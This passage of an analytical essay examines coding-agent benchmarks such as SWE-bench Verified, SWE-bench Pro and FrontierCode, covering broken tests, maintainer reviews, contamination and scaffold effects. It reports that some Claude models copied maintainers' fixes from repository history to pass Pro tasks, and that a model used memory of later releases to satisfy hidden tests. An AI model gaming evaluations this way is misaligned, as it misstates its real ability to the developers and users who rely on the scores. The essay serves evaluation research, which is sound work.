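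Requiring every point makes the score sensitive to small errors. If the points were independent, an agent that got each one right 91 percent of the time would answer only about 30 percent of questions completely. If the judge wrongly rejected 1 in 100 correct points, about 12 percent of perfect answers would fail. SWE-bench's human screeners had to judge the fairness of each task's tests only once, but a model judge can make a new mistake on every answer.

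### Who builds the tests and who can check them

Universities built GSO and CodeClash, and Stanford built Terminal-Bench with a non-profit institute. Companies built Multi-SWE-bench, SWE-PolyBench, SWE-bench-Live, SWE-rebench and SWE-Lancer. University and company researchers jointly built Multimodal, Multilingual, SWE-Perf, SWE-fficiency and ProgramBench. Academic benchmarks aren't independent of the industry either. SWE-bench thanks OpenAI, Anthropic, AWS and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz for support. These ties give some reason for caution, but most of the tasks are public and outsiders can rerun them, which is how Chen and colleagues found the weakness of SWE-Perf.

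Some companies, including Ramp and Snowflake, have built private benchmarks from their own code. Snowflake's, called SnowPR, has 65 tasks, nearly all from a codebase of 17 million lines in Java and C++. The fixes average 262 lines, about eight times as many as in SWE-bench. In its largest search for suitable tasks, Snowflake filtered 13,965 code changes with simple rules and a model judge, had agents inspect 384 of them, and kept 84 for people to review. Snowflake grades solutions with ordinary hidden tests.

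Because the code has never been public, no model can have memorised the fixes from public training data. Claude Opus 5 in Snowflake's own agent solved 62 of the 65 tasks at least once in three attempts. That is good evidence that the strongest models can also repair unfamiliar software, and that their high scores on public benchmarks do not come mainly from memorisation. However, allowing three attempts raises the score, and the task descriptions help by naming every new class or function that the hidden tests call.

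Outsiders can't confirm Snowflake's results, because they can't look for unfair tests or check how well it set up the competing agents. Snowflake also builds a coding agent for its customers, and a version that it so far uses only internally solved the most tasks. Some of its findings rest on very few tasks. It reports that agents succeed in 55 percent of trials on changes across Java and C++, compared with 80 percent for Java alone, but by its own breakdown only two tasks seem to involve both languages. A private benchmark is most useful to the company that owns it, which wants to know which agent to use on its own code and has no reason to bias the results.

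### Vague goals, long projects and other people

Even in the wider benchmarks, the agent does not decide what needs doing. Senior SWE-Bench shortens the request and CodeClash supplies only a goal, but both still set the problem and the criteria for solving it. AI research benchmarks such as RE-Bench, MLE-bench and PaperBench also set the problem, though they leave more of the method open.

Most tasks last hours at most, and the agent never has to deal with the later consequences of its decisions. CodeClash is a partial exception because each model keeps working on the same code. SlopCodeBench, which Kadam reviews, goes further by having agents repeatedly extend their own programs. In most runs, the code became more verbose and its structure got worse. Telling agents to write good code improved the first version but didn't slow the decline. A benchmark that grades only the first version or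 stops after six hours would miss this decline.

Hardly any of these benchmarks require the agent to work with other people. A programmer asks what a request means, argues with a reviewer and works around a colleague who is changing the same file. In SWE-Lancer's management tasks, the model only chooses between proposals. Yang and colleagues suggest that a developer could guide the agent through its design decisions on ProgramBench, but that would make the results harder to compare, because each model would get different help depending on what it had done so far. A script with fixed answers would give every model the same answers but couldn't handle questions its writer hadn't expected.

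## Whether maintainers would accept the passing patches

SWE-bench counts a patch as correct if it passes the tests. In the projects that supplied the tasks, a maintainer would also read the patch and might reject it or ask for changes. In March 2026, METR published a study in which maintainers reviewed AI agents' patches this way. Even after METR adjusted for maintainers rejecting some human work too, roughly half of the patches that had passed the tests were not good enough to merge.

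### How METR ran the reviews

METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models: the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of SWE-bench Verified and covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests.

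METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project as it stood when the bug existed. The maintainers reviewed it on GitHub and either accepted it or requested changes, giving their main reason for the request. METR did not tell them who had written a patch, though they may sometimes have guessed from the style.

METR was lenient toward the agents in two ways. It removed debugging files the agents had left behind, and it asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests because nobody had told the agents to write any. The maintainers couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks, so METR told them the patches had passed a set of tests.

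METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. This would be unfair to the agents if the tests often rejected good fixes. The maintainers therefore reviewed 31 failing patches for 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid fix. These patches were not a random sample, but the results hardly changed when METR corrected for the error rate they suggest.

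### The human control

Maintainers don't always agree on what is good enough. To measure this, METR included 47 gold patches in the review, which were human fixes that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers approved only 68 percent of them. On average, they rated the gold patches 90 percent of the way to something they would merge, so they did not think the rejected ones were bad.

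A model that always wrote patches as good as the human-written gold patches would therefore also have an acceptance rate of about 68 percent. METR divides each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model that matches the gold patches scores 100 percent. METR doesn't adjust the test scores, because all gold patches pass the automatic tests.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, passed the tests on 63 of the 95 tasks, or 66 percent. Suppose that the maintainers accepted its patches on 34 percent of the tasks, a figure METR uses to illustrate the method. Its adjusted score would be

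34 / 68 = 50 percent

and the gap between tests and maintainers would shrink from 32 points to 16.

Averaged over the five models, the real gap was 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it. These figures imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58 percent of tasks and satisfied the maintainers on about 23 percent, or 34 percent after the adjustment. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* reported that maintainers would reject between half and two-thirds of the passing patches, depending on the model, which is the range before the adjustment.

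The adjustment depends on only 47 human patches, so the true approval rate could be anywhere from about 55 to 81 percent. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Across that range, the average gap would be between about 16 and 30 points, so the gap is almost certainly real, but its size is uncertain.

It also varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, with Sphinx at 23. One person reviewed all the pytest patches and may simply have been strict. None of the patches came from Django, Verified's main source of tasks.

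A more basic problem is that the gold patches were finished work. The people who wrote them could usually revise them after a reviewer's comments, while the agents had one attempt and no feedback. METR stresses this and does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches. It thinks better prompts and scaffolds could remove many of the faults. One reader of *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a LessWrong post about the study, suspected that maintainers accept fewer than half of human pull requests on the first pass. That is a guess, but METR's control can't be used to test it because it contains no human first drafts.

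### Reasons for refusal

The maintainers sorted their objections into three main kinds:

- Poor code quality, such as needlessly long code or code that ignores the project's conventions.
- Damage to other code.
- Failure to fix the issue itself.

The reasons for rejection differ in what they imply about autonomy. A patch that ignores a project's conventions makes later work harder but still fixes the user's problem. If the bug is still there, the agent has failed and the tests have missed it. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* emphasises that many of the rejections were for functional errors, not style.

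The mix of failures changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to fix the issue. With Opus 4, many tasks moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality, and Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 passed the tests about as often as Opus 4 but wrote clearly worse code than the Anthropic models by this standard.

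Minor objections from maintainers can't account for most of the gap. METR also applied a looser standard, counting a patch as good enough if the maintainer thought it was more than 80 percent of the way to being mergeable. About 85 percent of the gold patches met this standard, but the agents' scores under it were still only about half of their test scores.

### Time horizons and the rate of improvement

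METR also converted both measures into 50 percent time horizons, using the repair times that OpenAI's developers had estimated.

| Model | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

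The exact numbers are not very reliable. The developers gave only broad ranges for task length, so METR treated every task of 15 minutes to an hour as taking about 30 minutes. Because the lengths then varied so little, METR had to extend its curves beyond the data to estimate some of the horizons. It also doesn't describe adjusting these results for the 68 percent approval rate of human patches. If it made no adjustment, part of the drop from 50 minutes to 8 reflects how strictly reviewers judged all patches, including human ones. METR concludes only that the tests overstate the horizon by a large amount.

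The evidence on the rate of improvement is much weaker. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but this difference, with a standard error of 5.5 points, is not significant at the 5 percent level. When METR left out GPT-5 and kept only models that were the best when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn alone, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the test scores.

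Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?*, the blog post discussed on LessWrong, goes further, concluding from the same data that language models had not become better at programming for over a year. The blogger tried three ways of predicting each model's acceptance rate from the rates of the others. A flat line had the lowest squared error, at 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for a single step upwards and 0.0129 for a steady rise.

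But five models are too few for this test to detect much. The blogger thought the chart showed a possible jump in ability towards the end of 2024, yet the flat line also did better than the version with a jump. Since the test missed that possible jump, its failure to find a later one is weak evidence that none occurred. Readers on LessWrong added that METR had mixed Anthropic's mid-priced Sonnet models with flagship ones, and that Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which many programmers considered a clear advance, were missing. The blogger conceded that nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for any model after Sonnet 4.5.

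### Models released in 2026

The closest thing to a later measurement comes from Cognition, the maker of Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 150 tasks. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the grading criteria for tasks from their own projects. Some criteria are "blockers", which a patch must meet for the maintainer to accept it. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and the rest earn points for qualities such as readability. Tests check behaviour where possible, and a language model judges style and design.

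In one task, the agent has to write a function, `LOG_WARNING`, that adds the word "warning" to a message and prints it to the error output, then use it for every warning in the program. For messages of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but the maintainer made this a blocker because if someone later changes where `LOG_WARNING` prints, the first line will appear in a different place from the rest.

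Opus 4.8 led in June 2026 with 51.8 percent on the full set and 13.4 percent on the 50 hardest tasks. In October Cognition released a second version with larger tasks and more blockers. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports scores of 45.5 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 42.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 28.6 percent for Grok 4.7, the next model in its comparison. The same three had scored 54.6, 53.3 and 47.6 percent on the previous version.

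The share of acceptable patches is at least as high as these scores and probably higher, because a patch that passes every blocker can still lose points on style. The standard may also be stricter than real practice. In 80 percent of the new tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, often because Cognition's review had found an overlooked case. Lu and colleagues give no score for human contributors, so nobody can adjust the results as METR did.

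Cognition sells a coding agent and keeps the tasks private, so outsiders can't easily check its results. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* marks the earlier version "Not enough info". The results still suggest that the best models of late 2026 often submit work that a careful maintainer would send back, but we can't infer from them how those models would do on METR's much smaller tasks.

A maintainer's approval isn't proof of good work either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged fixes that coding agents had written to make programs faster. It found that nine of them brought no significant gain or slowed the program down.

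Maintainers normally also want a test with each fix, but METR told its reviewers to overlook missing tests. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) analyzed 86,156 changes that agents made to test files and found that 80.2 percent had only weak explicit checks of the result or none. Such a test may run a function without checking what it returns. This figure has no human comparison. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) does compare the two, and found that the tests agents add resemble those of developers on the same project, but that agents were worse at keeping existing tests up to date.

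### What the tasks demand

A patch that every maintainer would accept is still evidence only about the kind of work in the task. Brand and Denain cite an Amazon analysis that classes 87 percent of Verified's tasks as bug fixes, 9 percent as feature requests and 4 percent as refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Even the tasks estimated to take one to four hours require changing only about 50 lines on average.

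Five projects (Django, SymPy, Sphinx, Matplotlib and scikit-learn) supply over 80 percent of the tasks, and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. Most programmers also have to design new features and decide how the parts of a system should fit together.

Brand and Denain still think a very high score would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects on their own, leaving engineers free for design and new features. METR's results weaken this claim, because the scores Brand and Denain discuss come from tests. An engineer who has to review and often correct the fixes has less time for that work than the score suggests.

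### Shorter requests

The issues in Verified also contain more information than most people give a coding agent. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 opening requests from developers' coding-agent sessions with 1,229 problem statements from Verified and SWE-bench Pro. In 88 percent of the real requests, the developer stated the problem and little else, compared with only 7 percent of the benchmark tasks. The rest of the benchmark tasks usually added details such as the steps that trigger the bug or the behaviour the user expected.

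Kim and colleagues then rewrote 381 of the benchmark tasks to match the real requests, kept the hidden tests, and ran seven models three times on both versions:

| Model | Original issues | Realistic requests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% |
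| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% |

The average drop was 6.4 points, and casual language had almost nothing to do with it. When Kim and colleagues changed the style of the bug reports but kept all the information, the average result of the four models did not change. Leaving out the steps that reproduce a bug, or the details of the user's system, also made little difference, but leaving out the desired behaviour lowered the average by 8 points. This probably explains why scores fell more on bug fixes (9.1 points) than on feature requests (3.7 points), since someone who asks for a feature has already described what the program should do.

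Agents may lose some points unfairly. In the online shop example, an agent that returned 0 instead of `None` would fail the hidden test even though its repair was sensible. Removing the description of the desired behaviour from an issue creates more such cases, and the tests can't distinguish these repairs from bad ones.

Kim and colleagues used only the first request of each session and didn't let the agents ask questions. In practice, an agent could ask what the user wants, or the user could correct it afterwards. They also didn't test any of the strongest models of 2026, such as Opus 5 or GPT-5.6, which may be better at guessing what people mean.

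### A score of 80 percent and unsupervised work

A model that scores 80 percent on Verified has passed the tests on 400 of 500 tasks. If maintainers judged its patches as they judged those in METR's study, about 230 to 280 of the 400 would be ready to merge, after the adjustment for human patches. The lower figure assumes that the share ready to merge falls below the test pass rate by the same proportion as in the study, and the higher figure assumes that it falls by the same 24 percentage points. The gap may well be smaller for newer models, but no comparable review has tested this.

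A score of 80 percent is good evidence that an agent can navigate a large, well-known codebase and usually produce a working fix when someone describes the bug clearly. This is very useful to a team that reviews every patch anyway, because a patch that needs another round of changes may still save hours.

A score of 80% is much weaker evidence that the team could stop reviewing patches. An agent working alone has no hidden tests to separate its 400 passing patches from its 100 failures, so someone would have to check all 500 to find the bad ones. SWE-bench also doesn't reward an agent for flagging doubtful repairs. An agent that correctly warned its user about each of its 100 failures would score the same as one that declared all 500 bugs fixed, although only the first would be reasonably safe to leave unsupervised.

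The length of the work is a smaller obstacle than the lack of an exact definition of correct output. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports on MirrorCode, Epoch AI's test of whether models can recreate existing programs. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours, a job the researchers estimated would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. It solved 56 percent of the tasks overall, though no model solved any of the largest. In MirrorCode the original program defines the correct output exactly, but on an ordinary project an agent can work for just as long without finding out that it has built the wrong thing.

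## Why OpenAI withdrew its support for Verified and then Pro

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped create 18 months earlier, and asked other companies to stop too. It said that many of the tasks that models still failed had faulty tests, and that the leading models had been trained on some of the answers. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. In July it withdrew that recommendation after concluding that about 30 percent of Pro's tasks were broken.

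Scores on Verified had almost stopped rising by February, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the cause was the models' limited ability or the test itself.

### 138 tasks that o3 could not reliably solve

OpenAI ran its model o3 on Verified 64 times and picked out the 138 tasks that it did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and when one of them reported a fault, another team checked it. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the tasks. OpenAI gives only percentages, but the numbers of tasks follow from them:

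| Fault | Share of the 138 | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand one particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check behaviour the issue doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| All faults | 59.4% | 82 |

Task 4551 from Pylint is an example of the most common fault. Pylint includes a tool called pyreverse, which draws diagrams of the classes in a program. A user had written a class with a value `a` that should be a string but starts out empty:

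```
class C(object):
    def __init__(self, a: str = None):
        self.a = a
```

Pyreverse ignored the type hint `str`, and the user wanted the diagram to show `a : String`. A programmer could do this by changing existing functions or by adding a new one under any name. The maintainers added one called `get_annotation`, and their test file imports it:

```
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
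```

If no function has that name, Python stops with an error before it runs any test in the file, so even a patch that draws the right diagram fails all of them, including tests of code it didn't change. Neither the Princeton team's filter for missing names nor OpenAI's 2024 screening removed this task.

In SymPy task 18199, the tests check more than the issue describes. The function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user tried `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`. Dividing 17 × 17 by 17 leaves a remainder of 0, so x = 0 is a solution, but SymPy left it out. Fixing this only requires checking whether p divides a and, if it does, adding 0 to the answer.

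The maintainers' pull request also resolved two other issues with the same function, which, according to the request's notes, now supports composite moduli (non-prime values of p, such as 15). The model receives only the issue about the missing zero, but the tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that issue but failed the tests for the other two.

### Asking models what they remembered

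To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in Verified. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's number, description, gold patch and tests. GPT-5 had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details, and could change that model's instructions, reword the question or write the first words of the reply. A judge model rated how much new information each reply contained. In the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given away too much. People reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

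OpenAI presents one example from each model as strong contamination, but they are not equally convincing.

Gemini's response is the best evidence that a model had seen the tasks before. GPT-5 gave it only the task number, django-11099, and asked for the task's text and patch. Gemini described the bug, in which Django accepted usernames ending in a line break, and wrote out the complete patch with the correct line numbers, which it could hardly have guessed from the task number.

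GPT-5.2 had a hint that Django shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It wrote the same two new lines as the maintainers, including a check for a missing password that the hint didn't mention. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but the maintainers put the lines after the code that looks for a username under another label, such as `email`. GPT-5.2 put them before that code, so Django would reject a login that used such a label.

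Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code from Astropy word for word. The maintainers' fix deleted those lines, so Opus had recalled the old code, which any agent attempting the task can read. This is good evidence that Opus had memorised part of Astropy, but weak evidence that it had memorised the fix.

OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks showed strong contamination in any of the models, so the examples could be typical or rare. It left out reasoning models and acknowledged that the three models it chose probably differed in ability, so they are a poor basis for comparing companies. A model that recalls a fix after persistent questioning also might not use it when repairing the bug.

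In OpenAI's ordinary test runs, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, django-14725, requires a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had perhaps added `edit_only` "around 4.1 or 4.2", and it implemented the parameter because hidden tests would check the new behaviour. The model used its memory of a later Django release to meet an unstated requirement.

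That supports OpenAI's claim that contamination helps models pass unfair tests. OpenAI went further and said that higher scores on Verified no longer reflect meaningful improvement in real software work. To support that, it would have needed to measure how many points contamination added, which it didn't try to do in its probe.

### How models passed tests that looked impossible

The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4 percent of Verified. If nobody could pass them fairly, the highest fair score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6 percent. In February 2026 the best announced scores were about 81 percent, so models seemed to have few solvable tasks left.

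Scores then rose well past that limit, to the 97 percent that Kadam gives for September. A system with that score fails 15 of the 500 tasks. Even if all 15 were among the faulty ones, it passed at least

82 − 15 = 67

of the tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had called "extremely difficult or impossible". (This assumes that the system attempted all 500 tasks with the same tests.)

Contamination is one explanation, as the `edit_only` case illustrates. An agent with access to the web or the repository's later history could also have looked up the answer.

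Models might also have passed these tasks by guessing well. `get_annotation` is a natural name for a function that reads type annotations, and OpenAI accepts that some models might think of it. But a system that relied on guessing would have had to guess right on 67 of 82 tasks, or 82 percent. If that is possible, most of the tasks were not nearly impossible.

Someone may also have repaired some of the tests. Epoch AI notes that the SWE-bench developers have fixed many tasks over time, but the fixes it describes were for tasks that did not run reliably, for instance because of an incompatible package version. Such repairs would not help a model guess an unstated name, so they probably explain only a few of the passes.

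The reviewers may have been too strict. One engineer's objection was enough to send a task for further review, and the developers who screened the benchmark in 2024 had often disagreed about which tests were fair. Some tasks may also have been extremely hard for the models of early 2026 but manageable for later ones.

Contamination and overly severe reviews probably explain most of the passes, but a total score doesn't show how much each contributed. Comparing Verified with issues newer than the model's training would also help here. If a model chose the names the maintainers used, but the issues didn't state, far more often on Verified, it would probably be relying on memory. Until someone checks this, a rise from 84 to 97 percent is poor evidence that a model has got better at fixing software.

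### Five percent or sixteen

OpenAI's figure is well above the 5 to 10 percent that Brand and Denain estimated in June 2025. They also started from difficult tasks, and rejected 14 of the 40 they examined, or 35 percent. They got to 10 percent by assuming that tasks solved by only one or two of the five systems they compared were faulty as often as tasks that none of them solved.

Applying their rate to OpenAI's larger set of difficult tasks gives

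0.35 × 138 ≈ 48

faulty tasks, or 9.7 percent of Verified, which is the top of their range. The two estimates therefore differ mainly because OpenAI's reviewers rejected 59 percent of the difficult tasks they saw and Brand and Denain rejected 35 percent.

Brand and Denain say they judged strictly on purpose to find an upper limit. They rejected one task because the issue mentioned only negative hours while the tests also covered negative minutes. But OpenAI had at least six engineers look at each task, and more reviewers will usually find more faults. Chance may also explain part of the difference, since a sample of 40 has a margin of error of about 15 points, though even 50 percent would be below OpenAI's figure.

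Neither team examined the tasks that models solve easily. Some of those may also have unfair tests that models pass from memory, or weak tests that accept wrong patches. So if OpenAI's reviewers were right about the 82 tasks, at least 16.4 percent of the tasks in Verified are faulty. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on a page that still gives the estimate of 5 to 10 percent.

### How Scale AI built Pro

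Scale AI had released SWE-bench Pro in September 2025 to address several of these weaknesses. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, describe 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, many of them business applications and developer tools, and say that a task may take a professional hours or days. The benchmark has three parts:

| Part | Tasks | Source | Who can see the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
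| Public | 731 | 11 open-source repositories | Anyone |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source repositories | Scale AI |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private repositories from start-ups | Scale AI and its partners |

Pro's open-source repositories have copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version of the code to share it under the same terms. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* argues that these licences make AI companies less likely to train on the code. The licences are only a legal deterrent, since anyone can still download the code. OpenAI's contamination probe found some memorisation of Pro tasks, but it was much rarer than with Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix.

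Scale also paid experts to rewrite vague issues, whereas OpenAI had thrown them out in 2024. For each task, the experts wrote a description of the problem, a list of requirements and, where necessary, the names that the tests would use. In the Pylint example, those names would have included `get_annotation`, so the model would have known what to call its function. The drawback is that the model receives far more guidance than a programmer usually would.

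Solutions in Pro are longer than in Verified, averaging 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. GPT-5 had the highest initial score, 23.3 percent, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 with 23.1. On the start-ups' private code, GPT-5 fell to 14.9 percent and Opus 4.1 to 17.8. Given the number of tasks, GPT-5's drop is larger than chance would usually produce, but Opus 4.1's might not be. The private tasks may also be harder, so these drops can't be used to measure contamination.

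### From 23 to 80 percent in eight months

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. Much of that rise came from changes in how people ran the test.

Scale AI first limited the models to $2 and 50 turns per task, and acknowledged that this held them back. It then removed the cost limit and allowed 250 turns. On Scale AI's updated *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scored 36.3 percent, 13 points more than before, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 led with 43.7 percent.

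Claude Fable 5 scored the 80.3 percent in Anthropic's own scaffold, according to Wombatech, a site that compares published scores. According to the site, GPT-5.4 had the best result under Scale's standard conditions in June 2026, at 59.1 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best result on the private code, at 47.1 percent. Because these are different models, the gaps between the scores don't show how much Anthropic's scaffold helped, but quoting 23.3 and 80.3 percent as one trend exaggerates how fast the models improved.

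The scaffold can even decide which company is ahead. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit organisation, ran several models in Terminus-2, a scaffold that offers only a command line. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares the results with those the developers had reported:

| Model | Developer's score | Terminus-2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 38.3% |
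| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.4% | 37.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | 56.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6% | 51.4% |

GPT-5.4 leads Opus 4.6 by 4.3 points in the developers' figures but trails it by 6.2 points when both run in Terminus-2. OpenAI's models did better when CAIS ran them in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, where GPT-5.4 nano nearly matched its published score. OpenAI's figures are therefore more useful to a customer who uses Codex, and CAIS's figures are more useful to someone building a different agent.

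### Fixes copied from the repository

CAIS had to repair Pro's test environment before it could trust its own results. The Docker containers included each project's full history, which contained the maintainers' fix. Verified had a similar flaw, which the SWE-bench team addressed in 2025. CAIS hid the history and blocked GitHub's web addresses, but warned that stronger models might still get around these measures.

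In May 2026 Datacurve, a start-up, published figures on how often models took advantage of this. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve drew 30 tasks from Pro at random, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a language model review the patches. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had looked up the fix and copied it in more than 12 percent of their runs. These copied fixes accounted for about 25 percent of Opus 4.6's passes and 18 percent of Opus 4.7's. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never copied the fix, and the Gemini models did so about 1 percent of the time.

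With around 90 reviewed runs per model, 12 percent is only about 11 runs, so the exact rates are uncertain. But the difference between the Claude and GPT models is large enough to matter for any ranking on Pro.

Datacurve also concluded that Pro's tests gave the wrong verdict on about a third of the runs, rejecting correct work in 24 percent and accepting incorrect work in 8.5 percent. In one case, the maintainers had moved some code into a small helper function and the tests imported it by name, so an agent that wrote the same logic elsewhere failed. The Pylint example had the same fault, which Pro's creators had paid people to prevent.

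Datacurve was promoting its own benchmark, DeepSWE, so it had a reason to find fault with Pro. Its reviewer was also a model, which can make mistakes. However, Datacurve published its tasks and run records, so others can check the findings.

In June, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, changed its Coding Agent Index, which averages three tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company replaced one of them, a hard subset of Pro, with DeepSWE because some models had copied solutions from the commit history. Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on the Pro subset and 64 to 84 on the other tests. The replacement raised Codex's index score from 65 to 76 and moved it ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8, although neither agent had changed.

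### The July audit

OpenAI then audited Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious, based on each task's instructions, its tests and models' attempts at it. Agents running on Codex examined each flagged task several times inside the repository, where they could run the tests, and a researcher made the final decision. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task. The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4 percent of the benchmark), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1 percent). OpenAI's estimate of about 30 percent lies between the two.

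The faults were overly strict tests, prompts that left out something the tests required, weak tests, and misleading prompts. The Decoder describes a task from the book catalogue Open Library that a model would fail if it followed the instructions exactly, because they specified one space and the hidden test required two.

This audit improved on the February one by starting from every public task, including those that models pass, so it could find weak tests as well as unfair ones. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4 percent of the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1 percent.

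No engineer reviewed the 445 tasks the filter passed, so the total excludes any faults it missed. On the other hand, the engineers knew that the filter had flagged every task they were given, which may have made them more inclined to find faults. Mixing in some unflagged tasks without telling them would have helped with both problems.

A high score is easier to reconcile with this audit than with the February one. Claude Fable 5's 80.3 percent means that it passed about 587 tasks and failed 144. The engineers judged 249 tasks broken, but about 69 of those mainly had weak tests, which make a task easier to pass. That leaves 180 tasks that should have been hard to pass fairly, and Fable 5 passed at least 36 of them:

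180 − 144 = 36

Copied fixes, memory or lucky guesses could easily account for that many. Because Pro's faults both raise and lower scores, nobody can correct a published score by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and did not name a replacement. It argued that the trouble comes from taking tasks from project histories at all. Maintainers write tests to check a particular change, often after a long discussion with the contributor, and have no reason to make those tests fair to someone who solves the problem differently. OpenAI called for experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models.

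### A competitor's verdict

OpenAI withdrew its support from each benchmark when Anthropic held the best announced score on it. Claude Opus 4.5 led on Verified in February, and Claude Fable 5 led on Pro in July. Between those dates, OpenAI reported a higher Pro score for GPT-5.4 than Anthropic reported for Opus 4.6. A company whose competitor leads on a benchmark has an obvious reason to look for faults in it.

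The faults are still real. Anyone can read the Pylint and SymPy tests and see that they do not match the issues. OpenAI also cited its own GPT-5.2 as an example of contamination, and by rejecting Verified it admitted that its 2024 screening had missed many unfair tests. Datacurve and Artificial Analysis criticised Pro before OpenAI did, although Datacurve's benchmark ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 first.

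OpenAI's commercial interest casts more doubt on its estimates of how many tasks are broken than on whether broken tasks exist. Its staff defined what counted as broken, chose the reviewers and, in February, chose which tasks to review based on its own model's failures. The conclusions would be stronger if a group that doesn't sell models repeated the reviews on a random sample of tasks.

Scale AI seems not to have published a formal reply to the July audit. The code repository for its *SWE-Bench Pro* shows that Scale had already removed some unsuitable tests in February, two weeks before OpenAI recommended the benchmark. These included tests that worked only in 2025.

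SWE-bench's creators have not answered OpenAI directly either, but in June one of them, Ofir Press, rejected the general argument that public benchmarks are invalid because models have trained on the answers. Press (2026) points out that scores on benchmarks such as SWE-bench and ProgramBench start close to zero, which he takes as proof that models don't memorise the answers.

He has a point, since many of the fixes were already public when Claude 2 scored 1.96 percent in 2023. Having the answers in the training data is evidently not enough to pass. But later models may have memorized more, and memorizing even part of a fix can help, as with `edit_only`, where one name was enough.

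### What launches have reported since

Companies now report scores on a changing mix of benchmarks. Kadam lists DeepSWE, Cognition's FrontierCode and SusVibes among those that dominate releases in 2026. SusVibes tests whether code both works and is secure, and in Kadam's own runs the leading agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks. Anthropic still used a SWE-bench variant in November, when it reported a SWE-bench Multilingual score for Claude Fable 5.2.

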